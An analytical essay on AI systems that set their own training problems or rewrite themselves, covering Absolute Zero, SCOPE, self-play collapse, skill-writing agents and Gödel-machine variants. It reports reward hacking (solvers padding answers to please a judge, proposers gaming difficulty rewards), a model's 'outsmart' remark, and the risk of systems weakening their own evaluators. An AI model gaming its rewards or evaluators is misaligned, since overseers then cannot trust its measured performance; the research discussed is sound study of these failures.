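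Defenders can answer that the AI would still be making paper clips, only with a better idea of what they are. But a better idea of the goal matters for self-education. If the translation program on the ladder learned that a good translation must preserve humour as well as meaning, it would still be translating, but it would have revised the standard it judged itself by. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020), a computer scientist's response to Totschnig, points out a similar gap between the fixed quantity a system measures and the more abstract goal people have in mind. A system could come to understand that goal differently while its measured score stayed the same.

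Totschnig's second, more ambitious point is that an AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal needs some value or principle behind it, and it would drop any goal it found groundless. Philosophers disagree about where values come from. Totschnig considers four possible sources: the objective world, reason, evolution and an individual's own will. He thinks a general AI should be expected to change its original goal whichever of these is correct.

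This argument moves too quickly from what an agent knows to what it cares about. A man may learn that his craving for sugar evolved when food was scarce, agree that it now does him no good, and go on craving sugar. Similarly, an AI might be able to explain why paper clips don't matter and still make them. Totschnig's conclusion follows only for an agent whose goals depend on its beliefs about what is worth pursuing. Some people seem to work this way at least some of the time, which is a reason to think a machine could, but intelligence alone does not guarantee it.

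Segerdahl (2022) complains more generally that participants in the debate assume they should project some human self-image onto future AI and argue only about which one. His complaint applies to the single-minded maximiser as much as to Totschnig's reflective philosopher. Nobody has built either, and a trained network need not resemble either.

Totschnig claims only that such an AI is possible in principle, and he agrees that the systems of his day had fixed goals. His example was a self-driving car, which has information only about traffic and so could never come to doubt the point of driving. Language models have far more information, including a good deal of moral philosophy. But in reinforcement learning, the reward adjusts a model's parameters regardless of any conclusion the model might reach about whether the reward measures anything worthwhile. Such conclusions can affect training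 only indirectly, through the attempts the model makes.

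## Models that write their own training problems

The Qwen3-4B agent chose its own tasks but learned nothing lasting from them, because its parameters never changed. Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models on problems the models wrote themselves. These systems are the hardest cases for premise 2, which says that present methods optimise a standard people give them. AlphaZero also produced its own training material, but only within the rules of one game. A model that can write any short program, or a question about any Wikipedia article, has far more problems to choose from.

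### How Absolute Zero works

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one language model writes problems as the proposer and tries to answer them as the solver. All the problems concern short Python programs, and each round of training has four steps.

1. The proposer receives a few problems from earlier rounds, with an instruction to write something different. It writes a program and an input for the program.
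2. Ordinary software, the executor, runs the program. It rejects programs that crash, return nothing or use certain risky packages. It also runs each program twice and rejects any whose output changes. The output of an accepted program becomes the correct answer.
3. The solver attempts the problem and scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The solver's success rate determines the proposer's reward. Training then adjusts the model's single set of parameters to make well-rewarded problems and correct answers more likely.

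Suppose the proposer writes a program that doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, and gives it the list 1, 2, 3. The executor returns 12. In a deduction problem, the solver gets the program and the list and must predict the 12. In an abduction problem, it gets the program and the 12 and must find a list that produces it. The executor accepts any list that works, such as one containing only the number 6. For an induction problem, the proposer writes several inputs for an existing program and a short description of the program. The solver gets half of the inputs with their outputs and must write a program that produces the right outputs for the other half.

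If *s* is the solver's average score on a problem, the proposer's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proposer receives a reward of 0.75 if the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, 0.125 if it succeeds in seven, and nothing if it succeeds in all or none. The highest reward, 0.875, is for a problem that the solver gets right only once in eight attempts, although Zhao and colleagues say that the reward favours problems of moderate difficulty. They also say that the model learns to propose tasks that maximise its own learning progress, but the reward measures only how hard a problem is at the moment. Oudeyer and Kaplan, who used learning progress for robots, measured it by comparing errors before and after practice, and nothing in Absolute Zero makes that comparison.

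The researchers started the system with a single program, which returns its input unchanged. The model then wrote string puzzles, searches for runs of numbers with a given sum, and a calculation of a triangle's area from its sides.

### What the model gained

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three sets of coding problems and six of mathematics problems, none of which they had used for training. The average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of that size in their comparison had trained on 57,000 curated problems and scored 48.6. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only on programs. Models that had trained on coding problems chosen by people gained 0.65 points in mathematics on average.

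Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from another developer, gained only 3.2 points from training on its own problems, compared with 4.5 from training on curated ones.

Zhao and colleagues also tested how much the model gained from learning to choose good problems. They switched off the proposer's training, so that the model still wrote problems but received no reward for their difficulty. A general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model, which had started at 39.8, reached 45.4 instead of 46.8. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came without training in what to propose. Removing the earlier problems from the proposer's instructions lowered the score more, by 3 points. These results are good evidence that a model can supply its own practice problems, but much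 weaker evidence that it can learn what it ought to practise.

The "zero data" in the paper's title also refers only to the reinforcement learning stage. The models had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. People chose Python, the three types of problem, the instructions, the banned packages and both reward rules. Under Absolute Zero, the model generated its own data and chose its own tasks within those three types, but it could not drop a type, such as predicting a program's output, in favour of more useful training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that future systems might learn for themselves how to turn proposals into problems.

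While working on a problem, the Llama model once wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and recommend human oversight. The sentence is worrying, but it does not show that the model had acquired a new aim. The reward still depended only on the problems and answers, and the researchers reported no behaviour that followed from the sentence.

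### R-Zero and Agent0

Two related systems also start without problems written by people. In R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, one copy of a model (the Challenger) learns to set problems at the limit of what another copy (the Solver) can do, and the two improve together. Agent0, by Xia and colleagues, extends the method to agents that use tools. Chen and colleagues call these methods the closest that existing training comes to an autonomous curriculum, and report that they work very well where a program can check the answers.

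That condition limits R-Zero, whose reward requires answers that a fixed rule can compare, such as numbers. Its Challenger can make a mathematics problem harder but cannot replace it with an essay question. Agent0 has a wider range of actions because its agent can use tools. But people still supplied those tools and set up its two roles, one agent to write the curriculum and another to carry out the tasks.

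### SCOPE, which writes its own marking schemes

Most work outside mathematics and programming has no single correct answer. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) extends self-play to four types of such work: long answers to questions, summaries, plans and pieces of writing. It uses three copies of the same model. The Challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it. The Judge, whose parameters never change, reads the same article and writes a rubric for marking the response. The Solver sees only the task and must search Wikipedia for the information it needs.

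For example, the Challenger might read about a bridge and ask why a city replaced it. The Judge's rubric could give marks for mentioning the flood that damaged the old bridge, the year of the decision and the cost of the new one. The Solver doesn't know that the rubric includes the cost, so it does better if it researches the subject properly. If *g* is the Solver's average share of the marks, the Challenger's reward for difficulty is

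$$f(g) = 1 - \frac{|g - 0.5|}{0.5}$$

A task earns the full reward of 1 if the Solver averages half the marks on it, 0.5 if the Solver averages three quarters, and 0 if the Solver gets everything right. Unlike the rule in Absolute Zero, this rule favours moderate difficulty.

Kwan and colleagues trained three models for three rounds each and compared them with copies trained on about 9,000 curated tasks. The Judge graded the answers in both cases, though stronger models had supplied the rubrics for the curated tasks. The scores are averages over eight sets of open-ended tasks.

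| Model | Before training | After training on its own tasks | After training on curated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

Kwan and colleagues also compared the trained Qwen3-8B with DR Tulu, a version of the same model that other researchers had trained for research tasks with the help of GPT-4.1. DR Tulu averaged 44.1 and SCOPE 43.1. The gap is this small because of creative writing, where DR Tulu scored 4.4 and SCOPE 28.4. Without that test, the averages are 49.8 and 45.2. DR Tulu also had to use SCOPE's search tool instead of its own. They present this as a reference comparison because the two systems differ in many ways, and the comparison with curated tasks in the table is much fairer.

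In SCOPE, unlike in Absolute Zero, it was important to keep training the Challenger, which sets the tasks. When the researchers froze the Challenger after the first round, the Solver improved only from 39.7 to 40.5 over the next two rounds, instead of to 43.1. By the third round, the Solver was getting 71 per cent of the marks on the frozen Challenger's tasks, which had become too easy. The two findings may be compatible, because the proposer in Absolute Zero shared its parameters with the solver and so kept changing even when it received no reward of its own.

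The improvement slowed after the second round of training. Over six rounds, Qwen3-8B gained 2.0, 2.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 points. It was still improving at the end, but the shrinking gains may mean it was approaching a limit.

SCOPE leaves more to the model than Absolute Zero does, since a model writes the standard for each task. But the Judge cannot learn, so it judges what makes a good answer just as the original model would. Kwan and colleagues also fixed the four types of task, the target difficulty, the Wikipedia corpus and the checks each task had to pass. The system is "data-free" only in the sense that nobody wrote tasks for it. It drew on millions of words of outside evidence from Wikipedia, so the mathematical results about closed loops do not apply to it.

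### How self-play fails

The checks in SCOPE were essential, including one that required the Challenger's task to relate to the article. Without these checks, the Challenger drifted towards generic tasks that earned it a good reward for difficulty but taught the Solver little. By the third round the Solver's score had fallen to 37.4, slightly below where it had started. Another rule reduced the Solver's reward for very long answers. When the researchers removed that rule, the Solver wrote longer answers, which the Judge tended to score higher, and reasoned less to make room for them. Its score fell to 32.8. People had to notice both problems and write rules against them.

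In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) study what keeps such systems stable. They separate the gate, which decides which problems enter training, from the reward for answering them. Earlier work had tended to mix up the two. Their gate admits a Python program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. They tested two rewards for the solver. One compares its answer with the program's true output. The other rewards agreement among the model's own 16 attempts, regardless of the true output. If 12 of the attempts give the same answer, each of those 12 earns 12/16, or 0.75.

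They ran the experiment in Python, where the model began with 14 per cent accuracy, and in a very simple language of 15 operations, where it began with 53 per cent. The proposer's reward depended on how often the solver failed. In some runs the solver failed if its answer did not match the true output, and in others if it did not match the output the proposer had claimed.

| Gate | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward based on | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the simple language |
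|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Truth | Truth | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | Truth | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Its own claim | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Truth | Truth | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Truth | Its own claim | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | Truth | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Agreement | Its own claim | 0.7% | 18% |

Even a solver that was never told whether its answers were right improved greatly when the gate was on. Every run in Python collapsed when the gate was off, including those that rewarded correct answers. The proposer then wrote programs whose output depended on chance details, such as the order in which Python listed the members of a set. The same program could give different outputs each time it ran, so rewarding the solver for matching one of them taught it nothing useful.

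The agreement reward failed for a different reason. The easiest way for 16 attempts to agree is to give the same answer whatever the question. Once they do, every attempt earns the maximum reward, leaving no differences in reward to train on. Oddly, this happened faster when the proposer's reward used the true outputs. Pu and colleagues think such a proposer writes cleaner problems, on which the solver's attempts converge more easily.

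Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more than the reward. This is right for Python but needs qualifying, because in the simple language, where every program has exactly one output, solvers rewarded for true answers stayed close to their starting accuracy without a gate. They explain that such a language already provides what the gate would. The gate is also a source of outside evidence, since the executor ensured that each problem had a right answer, even though the solver never received that answer from it. Outside evidence can therefore correct a system through the choice of problems as well as through the marking.

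Problems appeared in training well before they appeared in test scores. When the researchers let through 5 per cent of the programs that had failed the check, the gap between the solver's agreement and its real accuracy during training jumped from 0.16 to 0.44. Its accuracy on separate tests of the same skill did not collapse until they let through 40 per cent, and its scores on a broader set of tests held up even longer. A system that monitored only its own agreement would have mistaken the gap for success.

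Self-play can also run out of new problems. Chen and colleagues cite work by Dineen and colleagues in which proposers settled on a narrow band of problems that satisfied the reward, leaving the solver with little new to learn. Pu and colleagues report a ceiling even in their stable runs, because the proposer could generate only a limited number of new problems. A model that writes its own curriculum can therefore end up with a narrower one than people would have given it.

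Some of the instability does not depend on who writes the problems. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a fixed collection of programming problems, rewarding code that passed a grader. In one long run, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 25 to 81 per cent in the first 50 updates, then fell almost to zero by the 200th. A sequence of shorter runs showed the same rise and fall for two model sizes and several random starting points. Penalties for drifting from earlier parameters did not prevent the fall. Lin thinks the model first learned to use its existing skills better, then narrowed its behaviour to patterns that happened to earn reward.

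Stopping each run early helped. In sequences of ten short runs, the model ended with 11.8 per cent of problems solved under the basic method, and 22.2 per cent when the training software stopped each run soon after the expected peak and carried the best version forward. An update rule that compares each attempt with others at the same problem did almost as well, at 20.7 per cent, but the score still fell about 17 points from its peak within each run. Collapse is not inevitable. In Absolute Zero, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving on problems like those they trained on after 200 updates. But each round of SCOPE gave the Solver only 20 updates, and a short successful run is weak evidence that a method could continue indefinitely.

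### Which evaluators a system can learn from

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators in four levels, according to how far their scores can be trusted.

| Evaluator | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifiers | A program that checks mathematical proofs | Cannot tell an important theorem from a trivial one |
| Running the work | Test suites, compilers | Wrong code can pass the tests |
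| Learned judges | A language model that grades essays | Limited by the judge's own competence, and open to flattery by style or length |
| The model's own signals | Confidence, agreement among its answers | Easiest to satisfy without being right |

They call the link between stronger evaluators and stronger self-improvement "a qualitative pattern", not a measured law. Individual studies support parts of this pattern. Gao and colleagues found that as training keeps raising a learned reward, the true quality of the answers peaks and then declines. Tan and colleagues found that rewards based on a model's confidence strengthen the mistakes it is most sure about. A proof checker has neither problem, because it rejects invalid proofs regardless of the model's confidence or style.

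Part of the pattern may come from how researchers measure improvement. A proof checker or a test suite helps a system learn and also makes its progress easy to demonstrate. By contrast, it might be hard to tell whether a system has become better at writing essays or has only learned to score well with its judge. The ranking also treats each system as if it had one evaluator. Pu and colleagues rewarded their solver for agreement, the weakest signal in the table, but it still reached 67 per cent because the executor had checked the problems.

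The most reliable evaluators cover the fewest tasks, which is a serious problem for a system meant to direct its own learning. If it moves from proving theorems to writing history, it can no longer use its best evaluator. SCOPE shows that a learned judge can support some progress on such tasks. Kwan and colleagues found that the quality of the rubrics mattered much more than the grading. When a model half the size wrote them, the Solver's average score dropped by 2.8 points, often because the rubrics left out specific facts, so any answer on the right topic could meet them. A model four times the size improved the average by only 0.5 points.

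### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Even when training on self-written problems raises a model's scores, the model may not have learned to solve anything new. It may simply have become more likely to produce solutions that it already found occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish the two by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

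$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves one 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other.

| Attempts per problem | Base model's average | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 8 | 15% | 50% |
| 64 | 73% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model does much better with a single attempt. But from 35 attempts onwards the base model does better, because training has made one of the base model's two solutions common and eliminated the other.

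Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained with verifiable rewards beat their base models when both had only a few attempts at each problem, but that the base models overtook them when both had many. They concluded that this training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions the base model could already produce. If that is true in general, a model that sets its own problems would be confined to what it had already learned from human text, and premise 3 would be considerably stronger.

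Later that year, a group at NVIDIA replied with ProRL, a method that trains for much longer on a wider range of tasks and includes steps to preserve variety in the model's answers. Their trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt. This suggests that models in earlier experiments lost solutions partly because of how researchers had trained them. Other work that Lin cites supports this explanation. Rewarding a model only for success at the first attempt makes it cautious and repetitive, and some researchers now reward success within several attempts to encourage exploration.

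Work from 2026 has moved towards finding where each side is right. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Javadov and colleagues on when training can draw out abilities a model already has. They also cite Patel, who identified procedures that models can carry out but cannot learn to reproduce in their own reasoning through fine-tuning on worked examples. Patel's result concerns imitation, so it doesn't show that learning by trial and error would fail too. The self-play experiments also leave the question open. Zhao and colleagues recorded only one answer to each test problem, generated by always choosing the most likely next token, so their results cannot show whether the base model would have found the same solutions in 256 attempts.

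Pass@k is also an imperfect measure of ability. Answers in AIME, one of the mathematics competitions that Zhao and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23 per cent chance of hitting the right one in 256 attempts. Part of a base model's success with many attempts may therefore be luck, although luck matters less for programs and proofs, which are much harder to guess.

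The distinction between new and existing abilities is also less sharp than it looks. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 20 per cent of the time, so it completes the whole solution about once in ten million attempts. If training raises each step to 90 per cent, the model will succeed 35 per cent of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but in practice the trained model can solve a problem that the base model couldn't.

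AlphaZero, the extreme case, started from random play, so it could in principle have produced any of its later games by chance, but it could not yet play chess well. It learned by facing opponents always about as strong as itself, which kept each improvement within reach of the last. A language model that writes its own problems could progress in the same way, but it can learn only from problems it sometimes solves. How far it gets will depend on whether it can also come up with easier problems that lead up to the ones it cannot yet solve.

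## Learning after release and systems that rewrite themselves

Models that write their own training problems still stop learning once their developers release them. Dupoux and colleagues, who say that AI systems outsource their learning to engineers, consider this one of the main differences between such systems and children. A toddler with a new toy may poke at it, watch another child use it, follow a parent's instructions or imagine what else it could do, and she switches between these ways of learning without help. Engineers have to switch a language model from pre-training to reinforcement learning. In March 2026, Dupoux and colleagues proposed a design that would switch between ways of learning on its own.

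### A design made of three systems

System A learns from observation. It builds a model of the world by predicting what it will see or hear next, much as a language model predicts text in pre-training. Babies learn a lot this way. At six months they can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, and by nine months they have specialised in human faces. System B learns from action, by trying things and adjusting to the results. A baby learns little about walking from watching adults, and learns mostly by rolling, crawling and then taking a few wobbly steps.

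Each system can help with the other's weaknesses. System A cannot seek out useful data and is poor at distinguishing causes from correlations. System B can test causes but needs a very large number of attempts. If System A predicts the consequences of actions, System B can rule out many of them without trying them. System B can in turn collect better data for System A, for instance by turning an object over to show its other side.

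System M controls which of the two learns, and from what. It receives summary signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty or low energy, and opens or closes connections between the other parts without handling images or movements directly. When a new toy produces large prediction errors, System M might have System B play with it and System A learn from the results. It could also shut off sensory input and replay stored memories, as brains do during sleep.

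System M itself would not learn during the machine's life. Dupoux and colleagues want simulated evolution to produce it, using two nested loops:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathcal{L}(A_0,\ldots,A_K,\;B_0,\ldots,B_K)$$

$$(A_0,B_0,M)=\text{Init}(\phi),\qquad (A_{i+1},B_{i+1})=\text{Update}(M,A_i,B_i,\text{Env})$$

Here φ acts like genes, setting the initial versions of all three systems. The inner loop is one simulated life, in which A and B learn from an environment, Env, while a fixed M controls them. The outer loop scores the whole life with a fitness function ℒ, where lower is better, and adjusts φ for the next generation. People would write only the fitness function and the environments.

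A learner of this kind would choose what to learn next and keep what it learned, but its outermost rule would be fixed. Dupoux and colleagues accept that people pick up new ways of learning at school, and argue that a fixed System M could allow for this. System M would only have to direct attention to a teacher, whose lessons would change Systems A and B. That seems plausible for methods of study, but it is less clear whether such a learner could also come to reject the standard it judges itself by, since Dupoux and colleagues say little about how standards would change.

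Nobody has built the design, which its inventors call a blueprint. Parts of it exist separately, such as programs that pick the most informative examples to train on and agents that switch between quick reactions and slow planning. Combining them would take a lot of simulated experience, because each simulated life gives the outer loop only one score. A million lives of a million observations each would require a trillion observations to produce a million scores. The simulators would also have to be realistic and run faster than real time. Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous, broad learning is probably decades away.

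### Notes, skills and weights

Today's agents can keep some of what they learn without any such design. For example, an agent that does a shop's accounts might discover that one supplier writes dates with the month before the day. It could store this in three places.

The simplest way for an agent to keep what it learns is to write a note in a file that it reads before each job. Notes are easy to write and correct, but they help only if the agent finds the right one and acts on it. A skill is a larger package of instructions, often with scripts and examples, that the agent loads when a job calls for it. For example, the agent might write a procedure for processing invoices, with a small program that converts the dates. Further training could also change the model's weights (its parameters), so that it reads a supplier's dates correctly without looking anything up.

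Chen and colleagues compare how long such improvements last. A revised answer lasts only until the task ends, and changes to the weights during use last for a session, but changes to an agent's notes, skills and surrounding software can accumulate indefinitely. One likely reason the weight changes are so short-lived is that a company serves the same model to millions of people and cannot let one customer's data alter it for everyone.

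### Skills that agents write for themselves

If agents could write good skills, they could keep learning without any change to their weights. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science, and used fixed tests to mark each result. The human-written skills had to contain expertise for a whole class of problems, not the answer to a particular task, and the agents had to find the relevant skill themselves.

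Across 18 combinations of model and surrounding software, human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics (9.7). Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the relevant procedure the models had already learned in pre-training. In three of the combinations, the agent also had to write its own skills and then solve each task using only those.

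| Agent | Change with human-written skills | Change with its own skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

An earlier version of the benchmark, summarised in *SoK* (2026), showed a similar gain from human-written skills (16.2 points) but a loss of only 1.3 points from skills the agents wrote themselves. Self-written skills did worse in the newer results, even though the models were more recent. Li and colleagues found three causes in the records: some agents never opened the skills they had written, writing them took effort away from the task, and some of the skills gave wrong guidance in confident terms.

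The data-processing inequality helps explain why the agents' own skills helped so little. An agent that writes a skill before attempting the task has no new information to put in it, whereas a human expert may know something the model does not. Writing a skill can still bring out useful knowledge the model would otherwise overlook, but in these tests the drawbacks outweighed that benefit.

The benchmark itself has faults. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, checked its source code and reanalysed 7,554 of its public runs. They found problems in three tasks, including grader problems in two, and human-written skills appeared to add 74.6 points on those three tasks. Four tasks contained only placeholders where skills should have been, and one software harness loaded 48 skills of its own in most runs. Dropping the three problem tasks out of about 80 would lower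 the average gain by only about two points, so these faults don't explain away the benefit of human-written skills. Zhang and Long also found no single task on which human-written skills did statistically significant harm, so developers should be careful about discarding a skill because of a few bad runs.

Later work suggests that agents can write useful skills if they keep improving them. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a method that automatically optimises a generic skill. On SkillsBench, agents passed 60.7 per cent of attempts with the optimised skills, 56.4 per cent with human-written ones and 45.5 per cent with none. Skills that the agents wrote without this optimisation again lowered the pass rate, to 42.9 per cent. The optimised skills did best in software engineering, media and mathematics, but not in every field. They were also specific to each task, so the result is stronger evidence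 that an agent can learn a particular job than that it can build up expertise to use elsewhere.

### Changing the weights without forgetting

Notes and skills don't change the network. Changing it is riskier, because the same weights serve many purposes and training on something new can destroy old abilities. For example, suppose a network has only two weights, *a* and *b*, and an old task needs *a* to be 1 while a new task needs *a* + *b* to be 4. Training on the new task from *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 raises both weights equally, because they affect the sum equally. It ends with *a* = 2.5 and *b* = 1.5, so the network can do the new task but no longer the old one.

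It could have done both by leaving *a* alone and raising *b* to 3. A method called elastic weight consolidation, which Dupoux and colleagues list among the existing fragments of their design, looks for such solutions by penalizing changes to weights that mattered to earlier tasks. This works only while the network has enough weights that matter less to those tasks. If the new task needed *a* itself to be 2, no setting would work for both tasks, and the network would need some way to identify the current task.

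Preventing all change would also prevent learning. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, write this trade-off as a formula for robots that should go on learning in use. For a single update, it amounts to

$$v = U - p\,D - q\,R$$

U is the usefulness the robot provides before its next update, D is the penalty for changing faster than anyone can check, and R is the penalty for losing old abilities. The factors *p* and *q* set how much each penalty matters. The robot aims to maximize the total of *v* over its working life, with later updates counting for less. Suppose an update would add 10 units of usefulness, with penalties of 2 for D and 6 for R. With both factors set to 1, the robot gains 2 units by accepting the update. With the factor for lost abilities set to 2, it would lose 4 units and should reject the update.

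Nguyen and colleagues report that, instead of changing the main weights, researchers increasingly put new learning into small add-on modules that they can remove if something goes wrong. They also argue that some forgetting is useful. A robot with a new arm, for example, should stop moving as if it still had the old one.

Most humanoid robots in use reportedly stop learning once training ends. Methods that update a model during use exist in language, speech, robotics and other fields, but Dupoux and colleagues consider them minor variations on a rigid system and contrast them with a child, who learns a whole language after birth. Progress in such methods is hard to judge, at least for humanoids, because there is no standard test. Nguyen and colleagues propose measuring how fast a robot adapts, how much it forgets, what it loses during the transition and whether it drops any safety-related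 ability, none of which a single score on one day could show.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A system that directs its own learning should also be able to change how it learns. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are not feasible for practical software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine, introduced in 2025, tests each change instead. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

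It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and the program around it. Each round has four steps.

1. The software picks a parent from an archive of all earlier agents that worked.
2. A fixed procedure examines the parent's code and its past results, and writes an instruction about what to improve.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to carry out the instruction.
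4. The software tests the new agent on programming tasks and, if it runs, adds it to the archive.

The archive matters because a change that looks poor at first may lead to a good one later. The software therefore favours parents with high scores but also those with few offspring. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use for their own system, the chance of picking agent *i* is proportional to

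$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\alpha_{\text{mid}})}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where α is the agent's score, α with the label "mid" is the average of the three best scores, and *n* is the number of its working offspring. Imagine an archive of three agents that score 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If the best already has four offspring and the others have none, the software picks it only 16 per cent of the time. It picks the middle agent 55 per cent of the time and the worst 29 per cent.

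After 80 rounds, the system solved 30.7 per cent of the tasks on Polyglot, a programming benchmark, up from 14.2 per cent. Most of these tasks had not been used in the search, so the gain carried over to unfamiliar programming problems. The language model's weights never changed, and all of the improvement came from the program around it.

The method depends on the fact that rewriting an agent is itself a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at rewriting itself. Getting better at poetry would not help an agent in this way. When Zhang and colleagues applied the Darwin Gödel Machine unchanged to reviewing scientific papers and to designing rewards for a robot, its median score was zero on both. It did much better after they rewrote the fixed instruction procedure by hand for each field.

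### Hyperagents

In Hyperagents, which first appeared in March 2026, the system can also edit the improvement procedure. Each agent is a single program with two parts, one that does the task and one that modifies the program, including itself. The second part starts as little more than an instruction telling the model to modify any part of the code.

This freedom did not help in programming, where the system's score on Polyglot rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, a gain similar to that of the Darwin Gödel Machine. In paper review, where the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper, its accuracy rose from 0 to 71 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for a reviewer designed by people. The starting score of 0 is misleading, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. The system did slightly better than the hand-adapted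 Darwin Gödel Machine in paper review and robotics, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a system that had learned to improve itself in one field could do so in another. They took agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and applied them to grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The researchers froze the part that makes modifications and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader. They also transferred the two parts separately to find out which was responsible for any benefit.

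| What they moved from the earlier fields | Gain in accuracy on mathematics grading |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Only the part that does the task | 10 points |
| Only the part that makes modifications | 62 points |
| Both parts | 63 points |

The part of the system that makes modifications had learned something useful about improvement in general. In the earlier runs, without being told to, it had written itself a memory for conclusions and plans, and a tracker that compared recent scores with older ones. In one entry, it recorded that a change had made the reviewer accept 94 per cent of papers and diagnosed an overcorrection, which led to stricter criteria in the next version.

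Two details make this result less impressive than it looks in the table. The new grader also started at 0 because of its output format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. And when Zhang and colleagues let the systems run for 200 rounds with full freedom to modify themselves, those that started from scratch reached 61 per cent and those with earlier experience reached 64 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience in other fields apparently gave the systems a head start, but it is unclear whether it raised their final level.

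People still fixed the tasks, the scoring, the language models and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues report early results on letting the system change that rule as well. They do not claim to have shown improvement that accelerates or continues without limit.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluator fixed partly for safety and to keep experiments stable. A system that can change its evaluator can make the evaluation easier to pass instead of improving. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this while letting the evaluator evolve. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

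Their system divides its search into periods. Throughout each period, the same evaluator scores all the work, while rival evaluators develop alongside the agents. At the end of the period, the software tests every evaluator on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that human experts have graded. A rival replaces the current evaluator only if it scores better on this test. When this happens, the software deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators are not comparable, and the agents have to earn new ones.

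These tests are imperfect because they use a limited number of examples. If Q is an evaluator's true accuracy and every measurement is within η of the truth, then

$$Q(e_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ Q(e_{\text{old}})-2\eta$$

Suppose measured accuracy can be off by up to 3 points, and an evaluator with a true accuracy of 80 per cent scores 77. A rival with a true accuracy of 75 per cent could score 78 and replace it. Replacing an evaluator can therefore lower true accuracy, but never by more than 6 points.

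In programming, where ordinary tests already exist, Iacob and colleagues added an evolving code reviewer as a second source of scores. On the DeepSWE benchmark, the resulting agent solved 82.1 per cent of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0 per cent for a similar search with a fixed evaluator. Both agents used GPT-6 Astra at its lowest reasoning effort, and the model solved 68.8 per cent without either search. The improvement held at higher levels of effort.

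The method matters more where no automatic test exists, but the evidence there is weaker. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of papers by the evolved writer and 21.8 per cent of those by the writer that had a fixed reviewer. No person read the papers, and one reviewer accepted 5 per cent of the evolved writer's papers while another accepted 86 per cent. In mathematics, the evolved prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system. This advantage disappeared when Iacob and colleagues left their own grader off the panel, and the human-designed system produced more perfect proofs.

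The evaluators also needed correcting. A reviewer produced by the search with a fixed evaluator accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer treated the two kinds of paper about equally and was still right 80 per cent of the time. However, the researchers, not the system, noticed the bias and chose the remedy.

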